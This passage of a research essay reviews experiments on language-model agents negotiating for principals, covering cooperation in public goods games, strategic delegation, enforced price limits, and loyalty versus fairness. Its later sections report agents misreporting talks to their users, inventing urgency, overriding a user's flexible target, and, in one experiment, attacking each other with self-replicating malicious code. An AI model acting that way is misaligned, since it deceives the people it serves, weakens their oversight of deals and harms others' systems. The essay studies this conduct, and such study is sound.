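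Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of public goods trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps. Its training was the same in both conditions, so any generosity from training was easy to override. The procedure may have encouraged selfishness, though, because GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and one example list ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which the original prompt had not mentioned.

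In the ten-round public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, which limited how much o1 could exploit it.

GPT-4o was oddly tolerant of being wronged itself. It could pay 6 points to take 30 from a player who had behaved badly. It did so in 98 of 100 trials when the victim was somebody else, but in only 13 when it was the victim. Neither punishment could earn it anything in a one-off game, so a desire to save points doesn't explain the difference. (The two offences weren't identical, since one player took points and the other only failed to share.)

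*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In each round, copies could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The four chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions.

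More reasoning didn't always come with less cooperation here. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3, which had almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, contributed 14.3.

The groups of chat models did well with little punishment. They used at most one punishment for every two rewards, while people in a comparable experiment used about five for every three. A group that relies on rewards has a weak defence against a determined free-rider. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test this, because each group consisted of copies of one model.

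Neither study isolates the effect of preference training, because reasoning models usually go through it too and differ from chat models in other ways. But the results show that preference training doesn't guarantee generosity. Affonso's 2026 figures also suggest this, since most of those models forgave fewer than 5 per cent of defections.

### Training on the agent's own reward

Reinforcement learning on an agent's own score has the opposite effect. The standard method treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so it makes defection more likely unless that player already retaliates. Once both players defect, neither can raise its score by cooperating alone. Piche and colleagues saw several open models reach mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the coin game and a silent game about dividing hats, books and balls.

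Training can also make an agent bargain more firmly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that often rushed to agree when they met resistance and gave up a lot of value. After training that included reinforcement learning, they conceded more selectively. When they haggled over Craigslist items, the share of their messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3 per cent.

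This shows that training can remove softness, as it did for the cologne buyer, but not that preference training caused it. Practice could also correct a weakness that came from somewhere else, such as inexperience at haggling. Developers now often use both kinds of training, and the balance between them may partly explain why models from the same company differ so much.

### Misreading the game

A model may also give points away because it doesn't understand the rules. If so, its choices shouldn't respond sensibly to the payoffs, and its generosity should disappear once it understands the rules. Fontana and colleagues used a quiz to check understanding directly, and *Coopshift* tested how small models respond to payoffs. When a contributor's own return on each unit in the shared pool fell from 0.8 to 0.4, fully trained models cut their contribution rate from 42 to 31 per cent, so they understood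 at least part of the game. Base models' rate hardly changed, falling from 60 to 57 per cent.

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the checkpoints invented histories and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. On average, the checkpoints contributed 73.7 per cent of the time in the last round and 73.2 per cent when more rounds were likely. A player that cooperated only to keep its partners cooperating would have stopped in the last round. The result could reflect kindness or a failure to understand why the last round is different. Asking the checkpoints to explain the difference before they chose would help distinguish the two.

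### Familiar words and familiar stories

The word "cooperate" has pleasant associations, and a model has read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, much of it recommending cooperation. To find out whether a model is responding to such things, an experimenter can rename the options and keep the incentives the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did this with four open models. The table gives their cooperation rates against copies of themselves when they answered without reasoning first:

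| Model | Named game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Disguised game, "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 72% |

A model that cared about its partner's points should cooperate whatever the options are called. Without the familiar labels, the three larger models mostly stopped cooperating, and on six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels they cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. The smallest model cooperated more without them, apparently because it had learned to defect when it recognised the game. But labels can't explain all the cooperation in this literature, because Affonso's study and the one by Pal and colleagues both used single letters.

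If models are imitating what they have read, the tendency to cooperate should already exist in a base model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this in Llama 3 8B by estimating which option the model favoured after each of its 32 layers. The early layers favoured defection. Cooperation rose to 95 per cent near the end, then fell to 39 per cent at the last layer. The late rise disappeared when the options had neutral names, and it was already present before instruction training. In this one small model, then, the tendency to cooperate came from ordinary text, and later training adjusted it.

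The larger models' perfect cooperation with copies of themselves was also a poor guide to how easily they could be exploited. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired each of them with the 8B model, which nearly always defected, play collapsed into mutual defection. The reported scores imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of 50 rounds.

### Mistaking the counterpart for the user

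Chat models learn to serve the person who writes to them. In a negotiation, the messages come from the counterpart, so the model may start serving the counterpart instead of its principal. Claudius's customers were likewise the people it talked to all day. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the agent its own user in a private channel and seeing whether it becomes firmer with the counterpart.

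In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had an active user with agents that had only written instructions. They tested eight models in seven bargaining games, with a language model playing the user. Agents with an active user earned 13.7 per cent more on average and made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. They also told the counterpart that a flexible preference was a fixed requirement in 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for agents with only written instructions.

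But when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared, and agents earned 0.3 per cent less than with no user. When the user gave real answers, but only before the negotiation, the gain was 7.0 per cent. The agents seem to have benefited from what the user told them rather than from simply having someone to serve, which counts against the simplest version of the assistant-role explanation.

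It doesn't rule that explanation out. In the basic design, agents without a user could read the principal's preferences in their instructions, while agents with a user had to ask. If agents with the passive user also had to ask, they were missing information, which could have hidden a benefit from the user's presence. Pan and colleagues say their experiments do not fully explain why the agents' behaviour changed.

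Other experiments show more directly that an agent can take on its counterpart's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents deal with hotels, car dealers and suppliers. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Agents switched roles in this way in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and customers' agents did so more often than sellers' agents.

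Reasoning barely reduced slips in role, and some models kept making them even when told to represent only the customer. Making the agent state its role in a separate field with every message worked better, cutting the rate to 9 per cent in the GPT and Claude models tested. These slips can cost the agent's principal money even when the agent isn't acting out of kindness, but the main measure counted the slips rather than the financial losses.

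Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it gives models more practice speaking for a business than speaking as its customer. They infer this from the pattern of errors and did not compare training stages. Running the same hotel negotiations with checkpoints from before and after chat training would test this explanation, if the early checkpoints could hold a conversation.

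## What kind of delegate to send

A principal with a soft model can pick another, change the instructions, pay for more training or put software around the agent. The best choice depends on the delegates that other principals send, because an agent that earns well among cooperators may lose heavily among defectors. Economists call this strategic delegation and treat the choice of a delegate as a move in a game between the principals.

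### Why a tough delegate can help

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that people usually delegate because the agent is more capable, knows more or has more time. The economist Thomas Schelling described another reason in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A negotiator who cannot concede may get a better deal than one who can, and a principal can create this constraint by sending an agent with fixed instructions.

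Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. The buyer's agent has orders to pay no more than $45, and nobody can change them during the talks. A seller who knows this will sell at $45, because a $5 gain is better than none, and the buyer keeps $35 of the $40 surplus. A seller who doesn't know may hold out for $60 and lose the sale for both of them. Toughness therefore helps the buyer only if the seller can see the commitment and believes it. Even then, there is no sale if the seller has sent an agent that can't go below $75.

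Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied the same problem for competing firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). Take two firms that make the same product for $40 a unit, in a market where the price is $100 minus the total number of units. Each owner can reward its manager for profit alone, or put 70 per cent of the weight on profit and 30 per cent on sales revenue, which leads the manager to produce more. If the managers know each other's contracts, the firms earn these profits, with the row owner's first:

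| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner rewards profit only** | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| **Owner also rewards sales** | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

An owner earns more by rewarding sales whatever the rival does, because the rival's manager responds to the contract by cutting output. But when both owners do it, each earns $288 instead of $400. A secret contract brings no such advantage. A rival that expects an ordinary manager keeps making 20 units, and the owner who rewards sales then earns only $364. (When firms compete on price instead of quantity, the result reverses, and owners gain from managers who keep prices high.)

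A counterpart normally can't see a language-model agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether a limit the agent calls fixed is actually flexible. In one negotiation run by Pan and colleagues, a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Across the study, this tactic had almost no relation to payouts (a median correlation of 0.08), as we would expect from Schelling's argument when nobody can check a commitment.

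A counterpart could check a delegate's published instructions, or learn from experience how a well-known model behaves. But it would learn about the delegate's weaknesses in the same way. A principal would like counterparts to know where its delegate is firm but not where it will give in, which is hard to arrange with a widely used model.

Delegation can also keep a principal from changing its mind, even if the counterpart can't see that it has delegated. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural experiments in which people who had handed a game to an autonomous agent could not change course during play, which limited their emotional reactions to what others did. Whether this helps depends on the opponent, since resentment seems to have protected people against extortionate programs.

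### The payoffs between types of delegate

Piche and colleagues trained three types of agent for Trust-and-Split, the coin game with messages. Cooperators learned to maximise both players' combined reward, and defectors to maximise their own. Reciprocators were trained with Advantage Alignment, which rewards helping an opponent after good rounds and hurting it after bad ones. The table shows the average points per round for the principal who sends the delegate named on the left, ± the standard deviation across eight training runs.

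| Delegate sent | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |
| Defector | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 27.5 ± 0 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Reciprocator | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |

If principals can choose only between cooperators and defectors, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A defector scores 50.6 against a cooperator (T), two cooperators score 49.9 each (R), two defectors score 27.5 each (P), and a cooperator scores 17.5 against a defector (S). If the other principal sends a cooperator, switching from a cooperator to a defector gains only 0.7 points and lowers the other principal's score by 32.4. The stronger reason to send a defector is protection, because it scores 10 points more than a cooperator would if the other principal sends a defector.

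*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates control, or how well each agent serves its own principal, from cooperation, or how well the agents do together. Both depend on the agents' goals and capabilities. Two defectors faithfully pursue points for their principals but leave them with 27.5 each, which is a failure of cooperation. A cooperator that keeps giving coins to a defector fails at control, at least if its principal wanted the coins.

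When principals can send reciprocators, two outcomes are stable because no principal gains by switching delegates. If everyone else sends defectors, a principal gets 27.5 by sending a defector and 26.2 by sending a reciprocator. If everyone else sends reciprocators, a principal gets 41.6 by sending a reciprocator, 37.1 by sending a cooperator and 30.0 by sending a defector.

Suppose a share *p* of the other delegates are reciprocators and the rest are defectors. A principal's expected points are then:

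- with a reciprocator, 41.6*p* + 26.2(1 − *p*)
- with a defector, 30.0*p* + 27.5(1 − *p*)

The reciprocator earns more when 11.6*p* is greater than 1.3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 10 per cent. A principal who sends a reciprocator too early loses at most 1.3 points a round, while one who sends it after everybody else has switched gains 11.6.

The 10 per cent figure is approximate, because the 1.3-point disadvantage is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs. If a reciprocator scored one standard deviation lower against defectors, the threshold would rise to 19 per cent. If it scored one standard deviation higher, reciprocating would be the better choice at any share. If reciprocators scored one standard deviation lower with each other, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

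Much of that last variation probably comes from the two training runs that failed and produced defectors. If those two scored 27.5 with their own kind, the six successful runs must have averaged about 46.3, and the eight runs together would have almost exactly the standard deviation in the table. Under this assumption, excluding the failed runs barely changes the threshold, because the successful reciprocators do better with each other but slightly worse against defectors.

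The threshold also depends on the game. In the silent game about dividing hats, books and balls, reciprocators earned 109.8 with each other and 82.0 against defectors. Defectors earned 86.5 against reciprocators and 82.5 with each other. In that game, reciprocating therefore earns more than defecting once about 2 per cent of delegates reciprocate.

A principal can also do well by sending an unconditional cooperator, but only while other people's delegates discourage defection by retaliating. In a market with 80 per cent cooperators and 20 per cent reciprocators, a new cooperator could expect 47.3 points in Trust-and-Split, a defector 46.5 and a reciprocator 44.2. If reciprocators made up only 5 per cent, a defector would earn slightly more than a cooperator, and defectors could begin to spread.

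These calculations assume that delegates meet at random and can't refuse to deal with one another. A principal who could spot defectors and walk away would have less need for a delegate that retaliates.

### Prompts and training

Telling an agent to reciprocate takes little effort, but in Piche and colleagues' experiments it did not reliably produce cooperation in either the silent game or Trust-and-Split. The required answer format could also change how a model behaved. A principal who relies on a prompt therefore needs to repeat the tests after any change to it, even one that seems to affect only the layout.

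Training produced better results, but a firm that trained a delegate for one kind of negotiation could not assume that the same settings would work for another. Part of the method is having the agent practise against older versions of itself. When Piche and colleagues removed this practice in Trust-and-Split, the agents did about as well as before, and their scores varied much less between runs. In the silent game, the same change brought the agents down to the level of defectors.

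Individual principals also have little reason to pay for such training while most other delegates defect. But many principals use the same model, so a developer with a tenth of the market could bring a market like Trust-and-Split to the threshold by itself if it made its agents reciprocate. However, an exploiter who found a weakness in that model could use it against all of those principals.

### Limits the model can't override

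Software outside the model can refuse to send an offer that breaks the principal's limit, however persuasive the counterpart has been. This should prevent the worst failures in the negotiation experiments, such as Llama 3.3's over-budget offers in about half of its talks with an unyielding seller. A price floor that no board resolution could lower would also have stopped *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporters from talking the shop's prices down to zero, without the software having to check whether a resolution was real.

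Such a limit prevents deals that are worse than no deal, but it still allows poor deals within the limit. The cologne buyer paid exactly its $56 budget, so a cap at that price would not have changed what it paid.

A principal with a very soft delegate can set a stricter cap than its true limit. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the seller always pushes the agent up to its cap. With a cap of $100, the buyer gains nothing. With a cap of $50, half the deals fail, but the buyer gains $50 in each of the others, an average of $25. A delegate that closed every deal and split the surplus evenly would get the buyer the same average. But the seller does worse than under an even split, and a quarter of the total surplus is lost.

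If the software holds the true limit and the model never sees it, the model can't reveal it. This would protect against sellers who ask for the budget and against hidden instructions like those in the MIT competition. But the model might need some other guidance on price, or it could waste time on deals that the software will reject.

There is little direct evidence on how enforced price limits affect bargaining, but related checks have worked. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents placed group orders for several users. Preventing the agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. The compulsory checks in Anthropic's shop seem to have helped similarly.

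### Checking with the user

A delegate that asks its principal for guidance can avoid some concessions, but the principal then depends on the delegate for an accurate account of the talks. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the agent could consult its user in a private channel before and during a negotiation. The user had to approve the final deal but could not see the messages between the two agents.

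Payouts rose with a user present, but agents misreported the negotiation to their users in 13.0 per cent of cases. They claimed to have done something they had not done in 3.3 per cent, and invented a reason for urgency in 2.5 per cent. At least one of these faults occurred in 14.3 per cent of negotiations. The rates varied greatly between models:

| Model | Change in payout with a user | Negotiations with at least one fault towards the user |
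|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% |

In one sale, an agent urged its user to accept the price, saying the seller would not lower it, although the seller had never said so. A user who believes this may approve a concession the negotiation did not require. The user's final approval is then a weak safeguard because it relies on the agent's own report.

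Asking for less input made these faults less common but did not eliminate them. With the passive user, whose stock replies did not raise payouts, they still occurred in 8.6 per cent of negotiations. In one case, an agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and then blamed "the system". The faults barely correlated with payouts, so the agents were not getting better deals by misleading their users.

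Agents with a user were also more likely to describe the talks inaccurately to their counterpart, invent urgency or offer terms outside the agreed scope. They did so in 5.5 per cent of negotiations, compared with 2.6 per cent for agents without a user. Longer talks explained about a third of the difference.

The gain in payouts was 35.8 per cent when a buyer and a seller haggled over one good and 25.9 per cent when two players divided $100. There was no clear gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. In the main comparison, only one side had a user. When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, so some of the advantage could disappear if users on both sides were advising their agents.

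The simulated users may be more patient and better informed than a busy person. An OpenAI language model identified the faults, and the two models with the lowest fault rates also came from OpenAI. A check with a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing, though the shared origin is not evidence of bias. A principal could avoid much of the risk if the software showed the current offer directly from the negotiation record instead of relying on the agent to report it.

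### Reputation, contracts and mediators

A reputation system can deter defection even when two delegates meet only once. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches, each round had a 25 per cent chance of being followed by another. Tit-for-tat deters a single defection only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the defector's next partner, whether the same or new, knows about it. If defectors went straight from one match to another, 56 per cent of new partners would have to learn of their last move to reach that threshold.

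The record would also have to show who defected first. Otherwise, a delegate that retaliated against one partner would look like a defector to the next, which might punish it. Recording whether agents kept their promises would not be enough, because an honest agent can still be uncooperative, as in the group games of Shi and colleagues.

Customer ratings would be a poor substitute for a record of an agent's moves, because participants in Project Deal barely noticed the difference between models.

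A contract could instead impose a penalty for defection. In Trust-and-Split, a judge could use the revealed hands to identify a player who had claimed coins while holding the losing hand. A penalty above 0.7 points a round would remove the gain from defecting on a cooperator, but it would have to be above 10 points to make cooperation the better choice against a defector as well. Breaches are harder to prove in real trade, where a judge may struggle to decide whether a supplier cut corners or had an accident.

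One agent could also serve both sides. A mediator that knew both hands in Trust-and-Split could give every coin to the player who valued it more, and each player would average about 50 points a round. Paliskara and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where several users shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four, groups did better with one agent for everyone than with a separate agent for each user.

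The separate agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people. Appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget. But those users had a common task, while a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one. A shared agent would have to know both sides' limits, and each side would need assurance that the agent did not favour the other.

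### Loyalty and fairness

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate for people. According to a Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the company wanted to learn how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. A Chinese account, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The information came from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

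The case for loyalty is that a delegate spends its principal's money. Someone who sends an agent to buy a car does not expect it to look after the dealer's income. Human agents have similar duties. An American stockbroker, for example, must seek the best available price for a client. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower. A principal may want this among colleagues, but it would be a breach of trust without the principal's agreement.

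The first argument for sending a fair delegate is that agents loyal only to their own principals can leave both principals worse off. In Trust-and-Split, two defectors serving their principals' narrow interests earn them little more than half of what two cooperators would. Hard bargaining also makes deals fail. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer got a good result for itself against GPT-5.4, but failed deals reduced the two sides' combined surplus.

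Fairness also depends on who can afford the best delegate. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that capable agents could give bargaining skill to people who lack the time or money to acquire it. But she said agents could widen existing gaps if the best ones go mainly to people with the most resources.

Ruthlessness earned only 0.02 more in Project Swap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus had an effect six times as large. In a market of that kind, a principal gains more from a better model than from insisting on ruthlessness. But Project Swap involved books and colleagues, and the trained buyer in the cologne experiment kept far more than half the surplus in its deals. A rule that told every buyer to settle for an even split would cost that buyer's principal a lot.

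A fairness rule that binds only one side is even worse. A cooperator gets 17.5 points against a defector that ignores the rule, so principals would have good reason to abandon the rule. Reciprocity is easier to sustain, because the delegate can stop being generous when the other side takes advantage. In bargaining, the delegate would need to distinguish greed from an honest disagreement about what is fair. The agents built by Stastny and colleagues could do this when their lists included both sides' principles.

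Banning lies would not make agents share. When Piche and colleagues trained agents to maximise their own reward against copies of themselves, the agents truthfully reported their hands and then claimed all the coins. Their principals ended up with the same low scores as if nobody had been honest. Honesty rules may still be worthwhile for other reasons, including protection against an opponent that has learned to lie.

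According to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The document would let a principal choose between loyalty and generosity instead of leaving that choice to the model. If counterparts could read it, it could also serve as the visible commitment Schelling described. That might encourage every principal to sign a tougher document, with the same result as when both owners in Fershtman and Judd's model rewarded their managers for sales.

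Project Swap's researchers also suggest that agents may need an equivalent of the licensing exams that brokers and financial advisers must pass, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. An exam with a fixed set of opponents could miss serious weaknesses. In the Yale experiment, for example, only o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum. Training an opponent against the agent would be a more demanding test.

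### Sceptical but not paranoid

Anthropic is also weighing how suspicious its agents should be of other agents. One of the *Financial Times*'s sources said the company wants them to be sceptical but not paranoid. The right amount of suspicion depends on how long the two sides expect to deal with each other.

Suppose the other player in Trust-and-Split says that it holds the winning hand and asks for all the coins. If this is a lie, believing it costs the agent the 50 points it would get if both claimed everything. If it is true, refusing gains the agent 5 points now but may end the cooperation. Assume that it does, permanently, and that a lie would do the same once the hands are revealed. Each later round is worth 50 points on average with cooperation and 27.5 without it, so refusing an honest partner costs 22.5 points for each remaining round, minus the 5 points gained. The agent should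 believe the claim if the chance of a lie is below these levels:

| Rounds still to come | Highest chance of a lie at which believing pays |
|---|---|
| 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0 | never pays |

At the start of a ten-round game, an agent can therefore risk believing a partner that is probably lying, because it will find out after one round and can then protect itself. In the last round, or in a one-off sale, it should ignore any claim it can't check. If the partner forgave a refusal, early trust would be less valuable and the first three figures would be lower.

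Checking a claim is better than choosing between trust and suspicion, because a check need not insult an honest partner. GPT-OSS-120B failed to do this. A delegate could ask for an invoice or a second quotation when a mistake would be costly.

Too much suspicion also causes harm. 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* that suspicion among the agents in Anthropic's software translation experiment led some of them to use self-replicating malicious code. None of them had set out to exploit the others, so an agent that first asked why its files were changing could have avoided the fight.
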